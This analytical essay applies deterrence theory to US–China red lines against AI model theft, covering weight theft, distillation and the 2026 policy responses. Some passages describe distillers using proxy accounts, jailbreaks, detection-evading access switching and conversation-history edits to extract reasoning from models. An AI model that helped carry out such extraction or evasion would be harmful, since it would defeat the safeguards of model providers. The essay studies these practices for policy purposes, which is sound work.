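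"No copying of weights" and "no forged identities" are limits of the same kind. A limit of ten million exchanges is more like 49%. Nobody could explain why eleven million deserved sanctions and nine million did not, so a laboratory that went slightly over would expect the US to let it pass. A "large loss of capability" is also a matter of degree, and outsiders can't measure it.

The theory fits theft less well than it fits bargaining, because a thief and a victim have less reason to cooperate than two bargainers do. But neither gains from retaliation caused by a misunderstanding, so a line that both recognise would be somewhat useful to each.

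A rival can advance in small steps where there is no natural break. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling imagines a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, and soon the parents are telling the child not to swim out of sight. Advancing this way is known as salami tactics, a term that *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed to have got his rivals to cut away their own party in slices.

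Distillation is easy to increase in small steps. Anthropic attributed about eighty times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in its September 2026 report as in its February report. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but no single day's traffic turned a tolerable amount into an intolerable one. Weight theft is harder to carry out in small steps, because half a weights file is not a working model.

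Rivals can also test a line. Schelling describes a state that stops a convoy or flies over a border, calls it an accident if anyone objects, and otherwise treats it as a precedent. A laboratory could have a contractor open a few hundred false accounts and blame the contractor if the provider complained. These tactics can fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had tried small steps in Cuba and misjudged how much the US would tolerate.

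### Four weaknesses in a line

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studied how states gain ground without openly defying a threat. They often use a fait accompli, taking something outright and leaving the other side to accept the loss or escalate. Using data on all such seizures of territory since 1918, Altman found that states gained territory this way far more often than by threatening another state into giving it up. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. That share would be easier to interpret with a count of the gray areas that nobody seized.

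In Altman's theory, a line is vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

A line is arbitrary when the cases just on either side of it barely differ. Any cap on the number of exchanges is arbitrary in this way. A red line against stealing weights can be too, if it protects only models above a certain size. The abandoned export control on weights covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, and a thief could steal one without crossing a line drawn at that figure.

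An imprecise red line leaves people unsure whether an act crosses it. This is the main weakness of a line against distillation, because American and Chinese officials have not agreed on when collecting a model's answers becomes theft. A line against taking training secrets is imprecise wherever an engineer's general skill is hard to separate from a former employer's methods. A line against stealing weights leaves few doubtful cases, and a definition could settle most of them. One such case is the single layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered through an API.

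A red line may be clear but incomplete, leaving open another route to much the same gain. Under a line against hacking, a laboratory can still hire an engineer who knows a training method, and under a line against fraudulent access, it can still buy transcripts. A line that covers only weights leaves both routes open, but neither gives a rival a complete copy of the current model, so the line still protects something the rival can't easily get another way.

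Finally, a line is unverifiable if the state can't tell when someone has crossed it. Theft of training methods is the hardest to detect, because it may leave no trace with either the victim or the thief. Weight theft and distillation are easier to notice, though the state can't always identify who is responsible.

Altman also thinks Pakistan made gains through militant groups because it was unclear who was attacking, according to *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a South Asian Voices review of his later work. Resellers and shell companies similarly make it unclear who is distilling a model.

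The review objects that this kind of manoeuvring works only against an opponent who is reluctant to respond. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied positions at Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, without overtly using force. India used force as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan eventually lost what it had gained. The US could likewise sanction a laboratory that had found a gap in the US red line, but this would teach other laboratories that staying behind the line does not keep them safe.

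### A small model of deterrence

A simple model shows how much this matters. A laboratory is deciding whether to take something from an American rival. By crossing the line it gains $G$ more than it would by staying behind it, and if the US punishes it, it loses $F$. The threat deters the laboratory if

$$(p_{\text{cross}}-p_{\text{stay}})\,F>G,$$

where $p_{\text{cross}}$ is its chance of punishment if it crosses and $p_{\text{stay}}$ its chance of punishment if it does not. Only the difference counts, because a laboratory that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by crossing.

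Each chance has three parts. The US has to notice the activity (probability $d$), judge that it crossed the line, and be willing to act on that judgement (probability $w$). Let $c$ be the probability that officials correctly recognise a real crossing, and $f$ the probability that they mistake an innocent act for one. The condition becomes

$$d\,w\,(c-f)\,F>G.$$

Suppose the gain is 20, the penalty 100, the chance of detection 0.5 and the willingness to act 0.8. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real laboratory.

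| | Clear line | Blurred line |
|---|---|---|
| Real crossings that officials recognise | 90% | 40% |
| Innocent acts that officials mistake for crossings | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of punishment after crossing | 36% | 16% |
| Chance of punishment after staying behind | 2% | 12% |
| Extra expected loss from crossing | 34 | 4 |
| Gain from crossing | 20 | 20 |
| Does the threat deter? | Yes | No |

The mistakes in this table come from the unclear definition of the offence. Two officials with the same complete evidence could still disagree about whether the line had been crossed, and forensic errors would lead to further mistakes.

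Greater US resolve would not be enough to deter laboratories from crossing an unclear line. Even if the US noticed everything and always acted on its judgement, crossing would add only 10 to a laboratory's expected loss, half the gain. A penalty of 500 would just offset the gain, but even a laboratory that stayed behind the line would then face an expected loss of 60. The US would probably also be less willing to impose so large a penalty, especially in a doubtful case. If its willingness fell by half, the required penalty would double to 1,000.

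With the original penalty, the threat deters only if $c$ exceeds $f$ by more than 0.5. If officials recognise 90% of real crossings, the threat stops working once they wrongly accuse 40% of innocent laboratories. It fails even without false accusations if they recognise only 40% of crossings.

The $f$ in the formula represents assurance. Schelling admits he used a vague threat of anger to keep one of his children in line, until another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." The threat stopped working because good behaviour could no longer prevent the anger.

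A clear line can also fail to deter. Using the figures for a clear line, the US has to notice at least about 30% of the activity, which may be impossible for secrets that leak through conversation. Its willingness to act also has to be at least about 47%.

That willingness may be lower for weights than the seriousness of the theft suggests. Governments usually avoid harsh punishments for espionage because they do not want to suffer the same for their own spying, according to *Beyond Denial*, a study of cyber deterrence for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025). The gain from stealing weights may also be larger than 20. If it were 50, the clear line would need a penalty of about 147.

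### When there are several suspects

The model includes only one laboratory, but the US has accused at least six. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Alexander Wolitzky and the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, analyses a defender who faces several possible attackers. The defender has imperfect evidence of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party.

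The attackers affect one another even if they never communicate. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack with less fear of punishment. For example, if American officials came to assume that Alibaba was behind most large campaigns, Moonshot would have less to fear from running its own.

Better evidence does not always strengthen deterrence in their model. Reducing false alarms strengthens it, and so does detecting more attacks, provided that the culprits are no harder to identify than before. Failing to detect an attack is also better for deterrence than blaming the wrong party. But if the extra attacks detected are especially hard to attribute, they can make the defender's evidence as a whole less convincing, and the defender may retaliate less.

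Demanding too much certainty can also backfire. Suppose the US would sanction a laboratory if it were 75% sure the laboratory was guilty. More investigation might raise its certainty to 95% in some of these cases and lower it to 55% in the rest. If the US then acted only on the stronger cases, more guilty laboratories would escape, and all of them would know that beforehand.

The defender does better if it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. After an attack, it is too late to deter that attack, so the defender weighs only the risk of punishing the wrong party. When it commits beforehand, it also weighs the attacks that the policy would prevent. But the defender should not always promise more retaliation for every kind of evidence. Some evidence appears about as often when a suspect is innocent as when it is guilty, and punishing on that basis gives the suspect little reason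 to hold back.

A published red line is one way to make such a commitment. It would work better if the US also said what evidence it would act on. *Red Lines and Syrian Chemical Weapons*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, criticised the Obama administration for leaving this unclear after warning Syria's government not to use chemical weapons. Evidence that the weapons had been used was incomplete, and the paper argued that the administration's "ambiguous standards of evidence" and confused signals risked emboldening the regime.

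### The case for a vague line

Some strategists prefer a vague line because a rival can safely go right up to a precise one. If the US announced that it would punish anyone who collected more than ten million exchanges, a laboratory could stop at 9.9 million. If the laboratory knew only that the risk of punishment rose with the volume, every additional million would add some risk.

A precise line can also leave the state that draws it with less room to avoid a conflict. An opinion article in The Hill recommends President Eisenhower's approach to Chinese threats against Taiwan and Soviet pressure on West Berlin, which was to avoid explicit red lines. According to the article, he and Schelling both worried about countries committing themselves to an avoidable conflict. Eisenhower's government announced that it might respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island that Taiwan held near the Chinese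 coast, depending on whether the attack seemed to be part of an assault on Taiwan itself.

Schelling wrote that loopholes in a commitment are less inviting if the state that made it has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to. He compared this to placing an occasional booby trap where a reliable tripwire isn't available.

Siebens and Pytlak, writing for the Stimson Center, give nearly the opposite advice. They want states to identify the "actors, actions, and thresholds of concern" in their laws, treaties and public policies, and to work out in advance what they are willing to do about each kind of behaviour. They also want shared standards of evidence. They argue that this would reduce miscalculation, and that cyber deterrence depends more on political resolve than on technology.

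*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for clarity, in a different setting. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects involved. Hendrycks and colleagues want "clearly communicated escalation ladders", meaning that rivals would know which steps would follow as a dispute worsened. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a manageable technical problem, but defining the thresholds as a "wicked" problem with no clean solution.

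Critics objected to the proposal's thresholds. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, for example, argued that its red lines for AI development were unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that the proposal does name one activity worth deterring, fully autonomous AI research that builds the next generation of AI. They added that deterrence doesn't need precise lines announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite relying on loose words such as "reasonable".

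These examples give less support to a vague line against AI theft. Blacking out another country is clearly a hostile act, so the only doubt is what response a given amount of damage would bring. With distillation, it is unclear whether the act is hostile at all, since millions of customers collect answers from the same models every day. The word "reasonable" works in law because courts apply it to so many cases that people can predict the result, but Siebens and Pytlak point out that states have no central body to enforce the rules on cyber operations.

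A government that wants to punish theft has to know who the thief was. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require attribution, because a state would sabotage a threatening project before it succeeded instead of retaliating for an attack.

They concede that a threat to sabotage any project that reached "AGI" would not effectively shape a rival's expectations, because "AGI" is too vague a threshold. An undefined threat against "AI theft" has a similar problem. They suggest that states start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks, and that an early, limited response can also show a rival where the line is. The US could do this by sanctioning one reseller and publishing its reasons. The first company penalized would have had little warning, but every other company would know more about where the line is.

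Much of the disagreement goes away if a government can be precise about the forbidden act and vague about the punishment. Schelling describes the American commitment to West Berlin this way. Western troops occupied a tightly defined territory, so it was clear what they were there to defend. But nobody could say exactly how the US would respond to a Soviet attack, and the risk that events would get out of control was part of the threat. The commitment to Berlin as a whole was much looser, so when the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments were able to interpret their obligations as not requiring force. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this.

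For weights, the US could follow the West Berlin example by defining the act exactly and leaving the response open. For distillation, any cap on volume would be arbitrary, so the case for keeping it secret is stronger. A laboratory would still need to know which conduct was safe in any amount, such as using openly licensed models or buying access under its own name.

### Whether one lapse discredits other threats

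A broad red line is hard to enforce. If the US threatens to punish every form of AI theft but then leaves large distillation campaigns unpunished, Beijing may start to doubt that it would punish the theft of weights.

Schelling supports this worry. He argued that American threats were interdependent, because a state that failed to react in one place would not be believed when it promised to react in another. In his deliberately absurd example, the US lets the Soviet Union have California and then attacks in full force when the Soviets reach for Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", because by giving up California the US had practically told them they could have Texas. He also warned that making too many commitments would "cheapen the currency", as would happen if Congress passed a solemn resolution for every small piece of the world.

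Moving a red line after a rival has crossed it may not help a state's credibility. The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012) argued that the US, Israel and others had shifted their lines on Iran's nuclear programme so often that they were losing credibility with both Iran and other states in the region.

The model can show how the damage might spread. Suppose a Chinese laboratory believes there is an 80% chance that the US government is resolute and answers 95% of the crossings it recognises, and a 20% chance that it is reluctant and answers only 20%. Its overall estimate of American willingness is 0.8, as before. The US then announces a broad line that covers both distillation and weights. A large distillation campaign comes to light, nobody disputes the facts, and the US does nothing. A resolute government would let this happen 5% of the time and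 a reluctant one 80% of the time, so the laboratory revises its belief:

$$P(\text{resolute}\mid\text{no response})=\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.8}=0.2$$

Its estimate of American willingness falls from 0.8 to 0.35, so even with a perfectly clear definition of weight theft, the extra expected loss from stealing weights drops from 34 to about 15, below the gain of 20.

This result depends on the laboratory having expected a response. If the US had never included distillation in its threat, and even a resolute government would ignore such a campaign 70% of the time, the laboratory would learn very little from the lack of a response. It would still think the government 78% likely to be resolute, and the extra expected loss from stealing weights would be about 33. So a threat that covers distillation can damage the credibility of a narrower threat more than silence about distillation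 would.

Some scholars doubt that reputations carry over much from one dispute to another. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press examined how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War and in those over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that they looked mainly at the opponent's power and its interests in the current dispute, and much less at whether it had backed down before. On that view, Chinese officials would consider how much the US cared about its weights and what it could do about their theft, and would learn little from how it had handled false accounts.

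Berlin offers some support for this. The West did not use force against the Wall, yet several years later Schelling still counted West Berlin among the most impregnable outposts of modern times. He also insisted that the US had lost something when the Wall went up. The commitment to West Berlin had its own boundary and garrison, so the Soviets had good reasons to judge it separately from the response to the Wall. A threat against weight theft has nothing comparable to a garrison behind it. Until the US has responded to a theft of weights, its record on other kinds of taking, including its 2026 decision not to blacklist DeepSeek, may be some of the best available evidence of whether it would respond.

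Staying silent also carries risks. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022), written as Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border, acknowledges that an adversary can ignore a red line but concludes that "abandoning redlines altogether is not the answer."

### The pledge of 2015

The September 2015 agreement between the United States and China against hacking for commercial gain is the closest historical test of a line against stealing technology. It separated two kinds of activity, covering commercial hacking but not ordinary spying for national security. The threat behind it was credible because American officials had let it be known that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies.

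Chinese intrusions did fall, but the agreement can't explain the whole decline. The American security firm FireEye, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It pointed to military reforms in China as well as to American pressure, which included the indictment of five Chinese army officers in May 2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. A clear line backed by a penalty may therefore have helped for a time, but the agreement doesn't show that such a line could outlast worsening relations between the two countries.

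Compliance with the 2015 pledge was also hard to verify, because the same intrusion could break the pledge or fall outside it, depending on who would use the stolen files and why. If Chinese intelligence officers stole an American model's weights today, Beijing could say that the weights were for military use, which the pledge does not cover.

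## What the United States and China have done since 2025

US threats over AI have been vaguer than the threat that led to the 2015 pledge, when American officials made it known that they were preparing sanctions. During 2026, officials accused Chinese laboratories of distillation in a White House memo, in posts on X and in an intelligence advisory, sometimes hinting at penalties. By early December there was still no public report that the US had sanctioned or blacklisted a company for distillation.

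### The April memo and the bill in Congress

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. The offence therefore depended mostly on how the models were accessed, as in Fedasiuk's proposal. The office conceded that the resulting models do not fully replicate the originals, but said they perform comparably on some benchmarks at lower cost.

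The government committed to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Only the last commitment concerns punishment, and it does not require the government to impose any. Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, went further on X, writing, "We will be taking action to protect American innovation," according to MeriTalk. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security.

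The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would add penalties. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

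- it gets round technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

The condition about terms also covers a customer who breaches its contract under its own name. A line against fraudulent access would leave that customer for the provider to deal with. Maldonado objected to the bill partly for this reason. The bill does avoid an arbitrary cap on the number of exchanges by treating volume, coordinated accounts and the timing of a rival's model development as evidence of what the querying was for.

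Read literally, the bill's definition does not cover weight theft, even though the bill is named after model theft and its opening statement lists model weights among the capabilities to be protected. All three conditions apply to "such querying", and a hacker who copies a weights file has not queried the model. Other laws do cover weight theft, but a foreign government would learn far more from this bill about how Congress views false accounts than about how it views break-ins.

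The penalties would apply only to foreign parties. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and a committee of agencies would vote on adding companies to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. The Entity List vote would cover only attacks made after the government finished its first assessment, due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. A laboratory that stopped before the assessment was finished would have some assurance because it would escape the vote, though the president could still freeze its assets over earlier campaigns.

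The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security noted that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

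### The listings that Washington withheld

In June, Stan reported that the committee voted in 2025 to blacklist DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, including the memory-chip maker CXMT. The administration had still not acted on the vote, and Collins connected the delay to President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

Officials accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how Washington treats distillation. It is better evidence of how Washington uses the Entity List, because officials had finished their work on a serious charge and the White House still preferred not to act. A company that ran false accounts could reasonably expect the White House to be just as reluctant to list it for that.

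Washington had already narrowed the list's coverage in trade talks. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. After talks with China, the White House suspended that extension until 9 November 2026, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2025). During the suspension, a Chinese laboratory that expected to be listed had more reason to set up a subsidiary.

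### Bessent, Kratsios and Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the US could sanction the makers of overseas models if those models were "stealing from our great companies", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*. Asia Times quotes him as adding that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. A deliberate watermark would be strong evidence, but Bessent presented none in the interview, and he may have used the word loosely to mean a similar writing style.

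On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He wrote that the company had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said it had trained its models on Nvidia's GB300 servers, either newly acquired or used through Thailand. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, points out that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that K3 was distilled from Fable.

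Kratsios also tried to say what was allowed, praising "legitimate" distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models and condemning the "large-scale, covert" kind. Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted this as treating small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, and industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts, evasion or breaches of a company's terms as theft. This is the closest the administration has come to drawing a red line, and it gives honest distillers some assurance. It is still unclear how the line applies to a laboratory that distils on a large scale under its own name, in breach of its contract. Axios's summary counts this as theft, but it seems to fall outside the "covert" distillation that Kratsios condemned.

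Bessent wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks "cross the line into IP theft". This made the line less clear, because read literally, it means a company could run a covert, industrial-scale distillation campaign without crossing it. Bessent did not say what else would make such a campaign IP theft.

He did have a law designed to punish trade secret theft, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The administration had imposed the first sanctions under it on 24 February, according to the law firm Steptoe, so it was willing to punish some trade secret theft. The Act also allows sanctions on the chief executives and board members of foreign companies involved in such theft, according to King & Spalding, another law firm. The administration may have spared Moonshot because it doubted that a model's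 answers are trade secrets, because its evidence was weak, or because it wanted to protect the trade truce. Outsiders, including other laboratories deciding whether to distil, cannot tell which.

The American side was also divided. When Axios asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was "definitely a technical issue". On 23 July British and American government testers reported that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, so whatever Moonshot had taken had not closed the gap in one of the areas that worry security officials most.

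The threats did not visibly change what distillers did. The campaign to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning grew rapidly in the days after Kratsios's accusation, and OpenAI blamed the core of it on people working for Moonshot, the company the White House had just named. The large campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba and Moonshot ran from May to July, after the April memo and the message to Beijing. They might have been larger without the threats, but nobody has evidence of that.

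### From the September advisory to the chip rule

In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called their tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The advisory's recommendations were mostly defensive. Its findings could inform a decision to punish the companies, but none of the three agencies can put a company on the Entity List or freeze its assets.

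Congress moved in the same direction in October with a bipartisan bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor said it was "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead, and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Guidance could make stealing harder, but it would not penalise anyone who succeeded.

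By mid-October the US government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive new policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a response made up of technical defences, bans on government purchases of Chinese models, and support for American open models. Anthropic, for instance, isolated its models more strictly from one another and stopped users from editing conversation history, a technique that had helped distillers extract reasoning.

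The American government took its most forceful step on 16 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, American exporters had needed a licence since 2023 to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But a Chinese laboratory could still rent chips in someone else's data centre in Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires a licence for large rentals of this kind, and for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned users.

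BIS presented the rule as a way to stop companies evading existing restrictions, not as a response to distillation. Events that month also pointed to chip smuggling. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. He was under scrutiny for his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

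Two details suggest that the rule may be connected with distillation. BIS said that the Treasury, Bessent's department, and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Thailand, which Kratsios had mentioned in his accusation against Moonshot, is one of the five countries with new licence requirements. Both details are weak evidence, because the rule cites a general risk of diversion and also restricts Chinese companies that have never distilled anything.

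BIS released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. The Next Web noted that the April memo had also preceded a planned summit, by three weeks. The White House was therefore willing to risk some friction before a summit, though it seems to have been more willing to announce general policies than to penalise named companies.

### How China has replied

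China's commerce ministry answered the July accusations on 27 July. A spokesperson said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the American claims lacked evidence, had no legal basis and amounted to a double standard. The ministry argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. Lambert, who has no stake in defending Beijing, makes the same argument about Kimi K3.

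The spokesperson also said that "many U.S. AI companies have distilled from China's models", without naming any. The ministry was both denying the charge and treating the conduct as common practice. These positions are compatible, since Moonshot might not have done what it was accused of, even if the ministry would have considered it acceptable. But they leave U.S. officials unsure whether better evidence would change the Chinese government's view. The ministry added that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

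China then threatened to take "all measures necessary" against any action that "substantially harms" its interests. This threshold resembles the loss-of-capability test, because it depends on how much an American action hurts China, not on whether the action was wrongful. The ministry did not say how much harm would be substantial or how it would respond, so its threat was about as vague as Bessent's. It promised countermeasures again after the September advisory and in November over the chip rule.

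Beijing has carried out some of its threats. It restricted 56 American entities two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. But after the chip rule, it extended its pause on mineral export curbs. Its threat to retaliate against distillation sanctions is untested because Washington has not imposed any, which may be a sign that China's deterrence is working. Fear of worse relations was the reported reason for withholding the DeepSeek listing, so the prospect of Chinese retaliation may have protected Chinese laboratories better than American threats have protected American ones.

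China has also begun to control the AI technology its companies send abroad. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that its aims included preventing misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

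The American control on weights from January 2025, which Washington no longer enforces, similarly distinguished weights from API access. Officials in both countries have therefore treated the model as a strategic asset and its answers as something a company may sell abroad. A red line against copying weights would fit both sets of rules, and would fit them better than a line against distillation. However, a government can let companies sell answers and still object when a buyer lies to get them.

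### Whether each state could live with the other's line

China is reportedly working on a law against AI theft, and at the Chengdu talks in July its officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft. If Beijing copied H.R. 8283 and replaced "American" with "Chinese", an American company that trained a model on a closed Chinese model's answers, against the owner's terms, could end up on a Chinese list of attackers.

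For now, this would barely restrict American companies. The bill protects only closed models, and anyone can download Kimi K3 and many other leading Chinese models, so an American developer that distilled K3 would not break a Chinese version of the law. Beijing would be giving up distillation of closed American models, which its companies use heavily, in exchange for protection they rarely need. The bargain would become more even if Chinese laboratories started keeping their best models closed.

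A mutual line against break-ins would require more of the US. American intelligence agencies would have to leave the unreleased models of DeepSeek and Alibaba alone, or the US would have to accept retaliation when they were caught. The US has kept its legal freedom to operate in foreign networks, and the April memo, the bill and the September advisory contain no offer to limit it. But a line that bound only China would depend entirely on the American threat. A mutual line would also protect Chinese laboratories, which would give Beijing its own reason to respect it.

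### Empty threats or pressure by other means

On one reading, Washington keeps making threats it does not carry out. Kratsios promised action in April and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, but months later no distiller was known to have been sanctioned or listed. Just Security had conceded in May that the long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft was "a fair warning".

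The administration has not broken a promise to punish a particular act, because it never clearly made one. Its officials said that they would "explore" measures, that they had "the ability" to sanction, and that options were on the table. A laboratory that never expected punishment learns little from not being punished. But this cautious wording also made the threats weak from the start.

The other reading is that Washington and the companies have instead applied pressure through chip restrictions and technical defences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as caught between the US government and their American rivals. Better safeguards had reportedly contributed to the delay at Z.AI before the chip rule took effect. The Business Times reported that data centre operators in Asia were looking for American customers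 to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. Other things affect that price, but the search for new customers suggests that the operators expect the rule to reduce Chinese demand.

This reading better explains what has slowed Chinese laboratories, but it does not make the threats credible. In Schelling's terms, better safeguards are defence, and the chip rule applies whether or not a laboratory distils. Washington could use the rule as a bargaining tool by granting licences to laboratories that verifiably stopped distilling, but BIS has announced no such offer.

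Weight theft is mostly missing from this record. The April memo, the July statements and the September advisory all concerned distillation, the act hardest to separate from ordinary business. The US did not say in any of them what it would do if someone copied a leading model's weights.

### The instruments and their lines

In 2026, the American measures with the clearest legal force punished the theft of secrets or restricted Chinese companies in general. The measures written specifically against fraudulent access to AI models were a memo without penalties and a bill that had not become law by mid-November.

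| Instrument | Line it draws | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act | Break-in, and theft by insiders | A jury convicted Linwei Ding in January |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Break-in or other theft of trade secrets; distillation only if a model's answers count as secrets | First sanctions in February; none reported for distillation |
| 2025 export control on weights (ECCN 4E091) | None against a thief; it restricts what the owner may export | On the books but not enforced |
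| Computer and wire fraud laws | Fraudulent access | Courts have not settled how far they cover distillation |
| NSTM-4 | Fraudulent access on an industrial scale | Information sharing and defence, with no penalty |
| H.R. 8283 | Fraudulent access, and breach of a ban on training rival models | Approved in committee in April; not law by mid-November |
| Entity List | Loss of capability, or other harm to national security | Approved listing of DeepSeek withheld; none reported for distillation |
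| Emergency economic sanctions | Loss of capability, or other harm to national security | Officials threatened sanctions in July; none reported for distillation |
| November rule on remote access to chips | Loss of capability, with no offence required | In force since 19 November |
| China's draft controls on 23 AI technologies | Loss of capability; they restrict what Chinese companies may export | Draft, with advance registration in the meantime |
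| China's promised countermeasures | Substantial harm to Chinese interests | Not tested over distillation |
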